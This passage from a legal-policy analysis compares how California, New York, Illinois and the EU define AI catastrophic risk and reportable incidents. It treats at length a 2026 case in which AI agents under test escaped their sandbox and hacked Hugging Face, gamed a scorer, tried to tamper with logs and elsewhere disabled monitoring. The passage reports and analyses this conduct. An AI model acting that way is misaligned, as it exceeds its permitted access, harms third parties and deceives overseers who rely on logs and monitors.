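The July 2025 draft appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September, the casualty figure had halved. The committee's second analysis lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". These changes dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed "various definitions". They also added the exclusions for public information and lost equity, along with one for lawful federal activity.

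That list does not include the change from 100 people to 50, and the committee gives no reason for it there. Unlike the listed changes, this one broadens the law, because a lower threshold covers more risks. It may have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for what they had lost. The evidence that the California figure came out of bargaining is indirect. Legislators halved it in the same weeks that they were trading away other parts of the bill, and they did not lower the property figure with it, as they might have done if they had revised their view of how large a catastrophe is.

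The first version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul would sign the act only if lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended text copies California's definition, and with it the lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. New York thus halved its casualty threshold in a settlement that otherwise mostly weakened the law, for example by removing a ban on deploying certain models.

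The settlement also removed New York's stricter rule on causation. Under the first act, as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* quotes it, harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and different design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

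If a terrorist group used a model to design a toxin and killed 120 people, SB 53 would require only that the developer's release of the model materially contributed to the deaths. It would have done so if the model supplied a step the group couldn't have managed alone. Under the first RAISE Act, the developer could argue that the attack was a possible but not a probable consequence of releasing the model, because almost none of its hundred million users are terrorists. Read literally, the Act's requirement of a probable consequence could have excluded most deliberate attacks, which are a large part of what such laws are meant to cover.

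The three conditions applied only where a human had intervened, not where a model acted on its own, so the Future of Privacy Forum overstates them by treating them as a general standard for harm under the bill. The amended act has no such clause, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible. A developer could therefore still dispute causation, but now in a lawsuit and without a statutory test.

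Illinois was the third state to adopt the definition. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. In the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the figures, the listed conduct and the three main exclusions match California's word for word. An earlier version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website also contains the rule that lost equity doesn't count. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary adds "fraud" to the listed crimes, but the statutes name only the narrower crime of theft by false pretense.

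Three states now use the same figures, but only because of copying, as with the compute threshold. A negotiated number can still work, since legislators have to set the threshold somewhere and 50 is no more arbitrary than 40 or 100. But no argument for the figure itself would persuade a government that took no part in the negotiation and has different priorities.

The property figure will also fall in real value over time, so the definition will slowly extend to smaller disasters. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, but SB 53 contains no such rule. At 3 per cent inflation, $1 billion in 2036 will buy what about $744 million buys in 2026.

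### The European definition without a number

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines systemic risk without a casualty figure, a sum of money or a requirement of a single incident. Article 3(65) describes it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

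The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives this more content. Companies may sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the act. It specifies four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
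- cyber offence, such as large-scale, sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, which is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other risks that fit the legal definition. The first three entries on the European list overlap heavily with California's, though the wording differs. California's list has no counterpart to manipulation. If a model covertly swung a national election and nobody died or lost property, only the European definition could cover it.

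The main advantage of omitting a numerical threshold is that the law can cover harms with no natural unit, such as damage to fundamental rights or to an election. A law that defines catastrophe only by casualties and dollar losses has to leave these out. The European wording can also cover harm that builds up gradually or is spread in small amounts across millions of people.

The EU definition sets no numerical threshold, so it is unclear where systemic risk begins. A Californian developer can rule out catastrophic risk if its model could at worst injure ten people and cause $5 million of damage in any one incident, because those figures fall below the state's thresholds. A European developer must decide whether the effect on "society as a whole" is significant. The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" also requires a comparison with other models, because a danger that much weaker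 models pose to the same degree is arguably not specific to the strongest ones. A fraud technique could therefore fall outside the definition once small models could carry it out equally well, even if it did the same harm to victims.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and the attack kills exactly 50 people. If nobody else is seriously hurt, the harm falls short of California's threshold, but an attack that kills nobody and seriously injures 51 people exceeds it. The lesser disaster then counts as catastrophic while the greater one doesn't, which will sometimes happen under any rule that counts deaths and serious injuries equally. An attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 others probably qualifies too, because the natural reading of the threshold adds the two groups together.

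Even with a precise cut-off, the count may be disputed. If 50 people die and one survivor breaks an arm, the incident exceeds the casualty cut-off only if a broken arm is a serious injury, which the statute doesn't settle.

The single-incident requirement causes more trouble. A model with no human supervision might use one software flaw to destroy data at two banks, six hours apart, causing $900 million of damage at each. If the attacks count as one incident, the total of $1.8 billion is well over the threshold, but if they count as two, neither reaches it. They could be seen as one incident because the model and the flaw are the same, or as two because the victims are separate and hours passed between the attacks. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have avoided the problem, because it also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". SB 1047 covered a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure,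 and its threshold was low enough for either attack to meet it alone.

The same problem arose in insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and his insurers disputed whether two aircraft had caused one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Courts found one occurrence under policies that defined the word to include a series of similar causes, but a jury found two under policies that left it undefined. A short definition would have helped in SB 53 too, but the legislature deleted the words that came closest to one.

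Slow harm is even harder to count as a single incident. Suppose a model acting alone steals $25 from each of 50 million bank accounts over three years. The total is $1.25 billion and theft is on the list, but few people would call three years of small thefts a single incident. The July draft would have covered them as a scheme.

Suppose that a widely used model gives subtly wrong advice about drug doses and contributes to 300 deaths over five years. California's definition excludes this case because the deaths don't come from a single incident and bad medical advice isn't among the conduct it lists. Europe's definition might exclude it too. That definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the advice has a negative effect on public health and spreads at scale. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a developer could argue that it isn't, because weaker models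 would probably give worse advice.

Under SB 53, a risk doesn't count if it comes from a model giving out information that the public could also get, in a "substantially similar form", from something other than a foundation model. The exclusion clearly applies if a model recites a page from a chemistry textbook. It is harder to apply if the model draws on 40 published papers, resolves the contradictions between them and writes one working procedure for making a nerve agent, because the procedure isn't public even though each fact in it is.

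The words "substantially similar form" suggest that the exclusion doesn't apply, because 40 scattered papers are not much like a finished procedure. A developer could still argue that a competent chemist would have found the same steps in them. The exclusion might also start to apply later if someone posts the model's procedure on a website. The website would arguably be a public source other than a foundation model, so the risk from the next model that produces the procedure may fall outside the definition.

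Earlier drafts handled this case differently. The final SB 1047 excluded information only if it was reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person", so a paper in a specialist archive might not have been excluded. The early version of that bill, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, covered only harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to a covered model. This is the best of the three tests in principle, because it measures what the model adds, but it is also the hardest to apply. A developer would need to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet, and could not reasonably let either group build the weapon.

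### Estimating a risk before anything has happened

These cases assume that the harm has already occurred. Numerical thresholds then work fairly well, because officials can count the victims and add up the losses, though this takes time. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York gives 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one has occurred. A biological attack may take longer than that to make its victims ill. It helps that both states let developers amend their reports, but a developer may not know at first whether it has anything to report.

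The reporting duty is also ambiguous, because it covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose people use a model's help to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but the release goes badly and kills 12. On one reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised, though less severely than it might have, and the developer must report the 12 deaths. On the other, the risk materialises only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured. The first reading suits a law that is supposed to give the authorities early warning, but the text allows both. A separate item on the list covers any death caused by losing control of a model, but no such item covers deaths from a weapon that people built with a model's help.

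Before an event, the numbers settle much less. A developer has to estimate how likely its model is to contribute to such a disaster, and then decide whether that likelihood is "material". Two invented models show how much depends on the second step. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an incident that kills 100 people, for an expected toll of

(1/1,000) × 100 = 0.1 deaths a year.

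The second has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to one that kills a million:

(1/100,000) × 1,000,000 = 10 deaths a year.

Both disasters far exceed the threshold of 50 casualties. If "material" refers to probability alone, and a court drew the line at 1 in 10,000, only the first model would pose a catastrophic risk. If it also takes severity into account, the second model is 100 times worse. The statute gives no basis for choosing between these readings, and the casualty threshold doesn't help because 51 deaths and a million deaths both exceed it.

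Segerie defends somewhat arbitrary limits by comparing them with those for nuclear plants. His example of 1 in 10,000 a year is a limit on probability, whereas SB 53 limits severity and leaves probability open. Drafters could easily combine the two and define a catastrophic risk as, say, a greater than 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But engineers estimate a reactor's safety partly from long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and no comparable record exists for a new AI model. Two honest teams could produce estimates that differ by a factor of 100, and the exact number in the definition would mostly hide that uncertainty.

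In practice, SB 53 leaves the decision to companies. Each large frontier developer must set thresholds for judging whether its models have capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and describe its approach in a published framework. Two companies with equally capable models may choose different thresholds, and neither company's statements about its risks are unlawful if they are reasonable and made in good faith. Signatories of the EU's code also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to the EU's AI Office. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company has kept to its thresholds far more easily than whether those thresholds capture every material risk. When used as a forecast, "catastrophic risk" does poorly by California's own criteria for a good definition, because developers cannot be sure in advance what it covers, the determination is complex, and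 outsiders can verify only part of it.

### Whether ordinary legal standards are an answer

A lawyer might find this unremarkable, because courts apply words such as "reasonable" and "material" every day and can define negligence without a statute that lists every careless act. Exact rules also have drawbacks, as the examples of the 50 deaths and the two banks show.

American securities law offers the best example, because it attaches legal consequences to uncertain future events. Companies must not mislead investors about material facts, and in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the US Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material depends on weighing the probability of a merger against its magnitude. A Californian court that applied the same method to SB 53 would count severity as well as probability when assessing the two invented models. The court wouldn't be obliged to follow a decision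 about investors, but it could use the decision as a starting point.

A vague word like "material" can acquire a workable meaning through court cases, and securities law has had thousands of them. Shareholders sue when they lose money, judges publish their reasons, and companies learn from the rulings what they must disclose. Little of this is likely to happen under California's SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The incident reports and the assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. Catastrophes are also rare, so decades could pass without a court ruling on what "material" means in the statute.

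Regulators and auditors could help settle what "material" means. New York's new office can do so through its rules, but California's authorities, as Cooley notes, have no similar power. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and the auditors will have to judge whether a company's framework meets the law. The meaning could still differ from state to state. New York might choose a probability while Illinois auditors follow industry custom and California leaves the matter to each company. Although the three states use identical wording, no single court can decide its meaning for all of them, because each state's highest court interprets its own statutes.

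## Defining dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Besides casualty and damage figures, the American definition of catastrophic risk depends on three phrases about a model's conduct: "expert-level assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or crime with "no meaningful human oversight", and "evading the control" of the developer or user. The EU's category of the most capable models depends on the phrase "high-impact capabilities". None of these phrases contains a number, so disputes about them would depend on evidence of what a model did or could do. The first serious case for the American wording came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is a model that can use software tools and work through many steps towards a goal.

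### What would settle a disputed case

"Expert-level assistance" can refer to the quality of the help or to the difference it makes. A panel of chemists or biologists could test quality by grading the model's answers alongside those of human specialists, without knowing which were which. Researchers could test the difference by giving a harmless substitute task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only the internet. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed with the model and 12 of 100 succeed without it. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the model made no difference, so the trial would be only weak evidence that the model helps, even if every panel member rated its answers highly.

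Reading "expert-level" as a measure of quality fits the wording better, because the term describes the help rather than the person receiving it. The definition also requires that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm, which depends on how much difference the model made. A court would therefore need evidence of both the quality of the help and its effect. It would also have to decide what kind of expert to use as the benchmark, since a graduate student and a veteran of a state weapons programme would set very different standards.

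The phrase covers only the "creation or release" of a weapon, so it might not cover a model that helped a group locate and steal a finished device. It also refers to a model "providing" assistance, and a model that contains the knowledge but reliably refuses to share it provides none. Investigators would therefore have to test the model with its safeguards on and try to get past them.

For cyberattacks and crimes, the main evidence would be records of what people saw, approved and stopped. If an employee gives an agent a task, goes home, and finds in the morning that it has emptied 10,000 bank accounts, nobody supervised the thefts. The case would be less clear if a monitoring program had alerted a second employee, who glanced at the log and let the agent continue. If any human attention counted as "meaningful" oversight, a developer would escape the definition even if its supervisors were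 careless.

The oversight condition also excludes an obvious danger. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and causes $3 billion of damage, humans oversee every move. The model also hasn't evaded its user's control or helped with a listed kind of weapon, so SB 53, read literally, doesn't treat the risk of such an attack as catastrophic. The EU's code of practice covers this risk because its entry on cyber offence includes attacks that people carry out with a model's help.

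Listed crimes such as murder, extortion and theft require a particular state of mind. SB 53 treats the model's conduct as if "committed by a human" but doesn't specify that human's state of mind. Theft normally requires an intention to keep the property, and an agent that copies a password to finish a task may have no plans for it afterwards. A court could infer a purpose from the agent's actions or written reasoning, but a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why it acted. A "cyberattack" doesn't raise this question because it need not match any crime, but SB 53 doesn't define the word.

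"Evading the control" of a developer could mean getting around one restriction, such as a block on internet access, or defeating every attempt to stop the model. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment, and the developer notices three days later and shuts it down within a minute. The developer's logs would be proof that the agent got around a restriction, but also that the developer could have stopped it at any time, had it known. The EU's code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, while SB 53 contains no comparable description. Under the code, the quick shutdown would count against a finding that control was lost, though the agent's disregard of its instructions would count in favour.

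The statute's reference to the developer "or user" is also a problem, because the two may want opposite things. If a user persuades a chatbot to break its developer's rules, the chatbot has arguably evaded the developer's control. If the chatbot refuses, it has arguably evaded the control of the user. Most judges would not call an ordinary refusal an evasion, but they would have to rely on the law's purpose to reach that conclusion.

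In the EU, the evidence would come from comparing a developer's model with the leading ones. The developer can run the same benchmarks on all of them, but the results may not produce a single ranking. Suppose one leading model scores 90 in coding and 60 in biology, and another scores 70 and 85. A new model that scores 80 in both has the highest average of the three but trails one of the leaders in each subject. Article 3(64) of the AI Act gives no way to decide whether the new model "matches" them.

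The comparison also depends on capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. A company may keep its best model secret, in which case outsiders can't record its abilities and the standard may rest on weaker models. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, when it may be far behind the most advanced models and no longer meet the standard. The term "high-impact capabilities" therefore describes a model's rank, which is useful for deciding which companies to supervise but doesn't identify an ability that a law could forbid.

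### Thresholds that companies write themselves

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both leave large developers to set capability thresholds in the safety frameworks they publish. New York is slightly stricter. The New York State Senate's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, whereas the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The omission of a common standard was deliberate. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

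OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, in the system cards it publishes with new models. The table paraphrases both companies' thresholds, using the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
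|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI: Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks from a general goal |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
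| Anthropic: CB-2 | Significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |

OpenAI's cyber levels largely concern what a model can do by itself, so tests against realistic targets can provide fairly direct evidence. Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model enables people to do, which is harder to measure, but they at least specify who those people are. SB 53's "expert-level assistance" threshold does not specify who is being assisted. All four thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "well-defended". In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. If it had instead decided that the systems in its tests were not "well-defended", an official would have struggled to prove it wrong.

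The companies' thresholds also don't match the harm the statutes describe. OpenAI's framework concerns "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's figures are more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. A model that could help someone kill 200 people, but not thousands, might pose a catastrophic risk under California's law without reaching any threshold in OpenAI's framework. It isn't clear that this mismatch would break the law, because the provision that requires thresholds also lets the company define them.

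Whether such a threshold is a legal definition depends on which features of a definition matter. It has legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first failure and $3 million for each later one. Officials can hold a company to its own framework, much as American regulators act against companies that break their published privacy policies. But the company can also rewrite the framework without anyone's approval, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. By August 2026 OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules because its agents had escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

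A statutory definition applies equally to every company in its scope, but the thresholds in a developer's own framework under SB 53 are closer to enforceable promises. Two developers could release equally dangerous models with the same safeguards, and only the one with the stricter framework would have broken the law. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less.

An early dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce even a company's own promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. As Fortune (2026) reports, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards. OpenAI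 replied that the group had misread the framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report released with the model, which described more narrowly when the safeguards were needed.

OpenAI thus wrote the rule, interpreted it and was bound by it. In a contract dispute, a judge may read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, but a judge applying a penalty may read unclear wording in the defendant's favour. No court has decided which approach suits a safety framework. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would not settle the matter, because it protects what a company says about its compliance, not a failure to apply the safeguards.

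### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August 2026. In July it had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. From 8 July, agents got onto the internet anyway. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, might hold material that would help them pass the tests. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems, running code on 41 of its servers and downloading four private code repositories.

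Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

OpenAI also gave limited access to three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days through an unsanctioned message board. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. It also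 reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards or response had been.

The breach fits two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, because it was a cyberattack and the agents evaded restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them. OpenAI could try to argue that humans were overseeing the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. But that alert concerned earlier activity inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach at Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so nobody at the company was meaningfully supervising the attack itself.

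### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three kinds of conduct help determine which risks a developer must assess. Reporting duties depend on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. New York and Illinois use the same list as California, but only California's law was in force in July 2026.

One of the models was unreleased, but SB 53's definition doesn't require release, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident arose from internal use. The models' size is also unlikely to exclude them from the definition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats both as frontier models.

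One kind of incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. The agents compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Even if they had copied the weights of its best model, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach under this heading, because it injured nobody.

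Another kind is harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The damage at Hugging Face was nowhere near $1 billion. The broad reading of this phrase allows a catastrophic risk to materialise in a milder form, so someone could argue that the breach was a small instance of a much larger danger. They would first have to show a foreseeable and material risk that agents in such a test would cause $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That would be difficult, though easier than before July.

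Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The agents had escaped their test environment and spent days attacking another company, so OpenAI had arguably lost control of them. A lawyer could reply that OpenAI was able to stop the tests as soon as it understood what was happening. Either way, the loss of control wouldn't be reportable, because it led to stolen credentials and compromised servers, not death or injury.

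The remaining kind, which requires no injury, covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the breach might meet each condition but found it far from clear that it met all of them.

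They were unsure about deception partly because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation supplied some of the missing evidence. In the summary version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days on tricking the automated scorer into accepting the cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

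Fooling a scorer is deceptive, but OpenAI could say that because a scorer measures performance, it is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. That argument is harder to make about logs, because a developer uses them to find out what its agents have done. An attempt at tampering is probably enough, even if it fails, because the statute refers to a model that uses deception "to subvert" controls, which describes a purpose.

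Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the text supports them. The exception applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. The wider reading also fits poorly with OpenAI's description of the agents' actions as unintended. The best argument for the wider reading is that a hacking test invites a model to get past security controls and that hacking involves some concealment, but an invitation to break into a practice target hardly extends to altering the records of the test.

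The condition of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to assess. Arnold and Llerena think that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the disasters the statute describes. They also point out that most improvements in AI increase the potential consequences of what an agent does, so a loose reading of the condition would cover nearly all of them. But one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot".

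The statute doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the baseline is the risk that existed the day before, the breach may have changed little, because the agents already had these abilities. If it is the risk that people had previously recognised, the case for an increase is much stronger, because the breach revealed that hundreds of agents could cooperate in an attack on an outside company without instructions to do so. The word "demonstrates" fits the second baseline slightly better. On that reading, and with the evidence of log tampering, one can reasonably argue that the breach was reportable.

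### How California's authorities have read the law

The state's emergency office, which receives the reports, disagreed. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the quoted remarks, neither of them said which condition the breach failed to meet.

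Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings. His reading may have been reasonable given what the public knew then, but it can't have taken account of the published evidence on deception. It also doesn't bind a court or the attorney general, who enforces the statute. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is difficult for outsiders to judge because the reports are confidential.

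The state may have received some information another way. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary could include an escape from a test environment even if the escape was not a reportable incident. However, the duty covers only assessments that a developer has made, and these summaries are confidential too.

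In September, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach. He said that developers have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models do not commit cyberattacks, even during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, court orders and the surrender of profits.

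Neither claim arises under SB 53. The state can win without relying on SB 53, but the court might still have to interpret it, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. Bonta seems to have found general laws on deceptive business and public harm easier to use than the statute written for frontier AI. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims, and the definition of a critical safety incident has not been tested in litigation.

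The lawsuit also raises a stronger candidate for the deception category. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were in use, not being tested, the exception for evaluations would probably not apply. The state would still have to prove that they used deception. An agent that switches off an alarm has subverted monitoring, but it may not have deceived anyone unless it did so to keep people from noticing. The state would also have to show increased catastrophic risk, which would be as difficult as before.

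### The European "serious incident"

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

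The Hugging Face breach clearly doesn't meet the condition on death and health, and it doesn't seem to meet the one on infrastructure either. A platform for sharing AI models probably isn't critical infrastructure. Even if it were, the disruption would have to be irreversible, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion.

Fundamental rights are a more promising basis. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents used Hugging Face users' credentials and reached some of the company's internal data. If this included personal data from people in the EU, a regulator could argue that the incident led to a breach of data protection law. The regulator would have to identify who breached their duty, which might be OpenAI for letting its agents take the data or Hugging Face for failing to protect it.

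The agents also copied private code and gained access to production servers, which might count as serious harm to property. The AI Act sets no monetary threshold for such harm, so a breach that costs its victim $5 million could qualify in the EU but fall far below California's damage threshold. But a company can't know in advance how much harm is "serious", or whether copying code harms property when the owner still has the original.

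The EU's code of practice fits the incident more closely. Its signatories, including OpenAI, agree to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code specifically mentions cyberattacks. If that clause applied, OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July, five days after it made the connection to Hugging Face. If the breach had been reportable in California, the state's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August.

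It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the prototype. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, which carried out most of the attack. A regulator could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and that the exclusion would not apply to that model if it was on the EU market by then. The regulator could also argue that a test becomes a real-world test when the agents reach another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that it had not planned a real-world test.

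### Incidents the conditions leave out

The requirement of bodily injury excludes the events that would give the earliest warning. If foreign spies copied the weights of a frontier model, the theft would not be reportable in California as a theft of weights until somebody was hurt, by which time the spies would have had the model for months or years. The same requirement excludes most losses of control. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office of more than 80 "loss-of-control incidents" that occurred during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of them as a critical safety incident unless it caused injury or fitted another category.

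California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to incidents that injured no one, provided they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, the theft of a model's weights and the critical failure of its controls. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill would have covered the conduct, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach increased the risk, as it can under SB 53's deception category.

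Arnold and Llerena object to such conditions because officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a wider danger, until they have the information a report is meant to provide. In the July breach, for example, the evidence that agents had tried to tamper with logs became public more than a month after the attack, and only because OpenAI had chosen to let outsiders investigate. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm resulted, and would also consider covering unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures. Covering those events would catch more incidents, but "unexpected" and "advanced" are no easier to apply than the terms they would replace.

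OpenAI has proposed narrower wording. In August it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the amendment would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This plainly covers the July breach, and investigators could apply it by examining what an agent did to another company's systems. But the definition is too closely tailored to that breach. It would not cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring or copied its own weights to a hidden server inside the company, because no third party would be involved.

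The international aviation rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention define a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and an attachment lists typical examples, such as near collisions that require an avoidance manoeuvre. Investigators can recognise most of these from flight data and radar even if everyone lands safely. An AI law could likewise list events such as an AI agent entering an outside company's systems without permission, or continuing to act after its developer has ordered it to stop. Logs would often be enough to establish that either had happened, without anyone first having to estimate whether a catastrophe had become more likely.

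## How China's rules define advanced AI and severe risk

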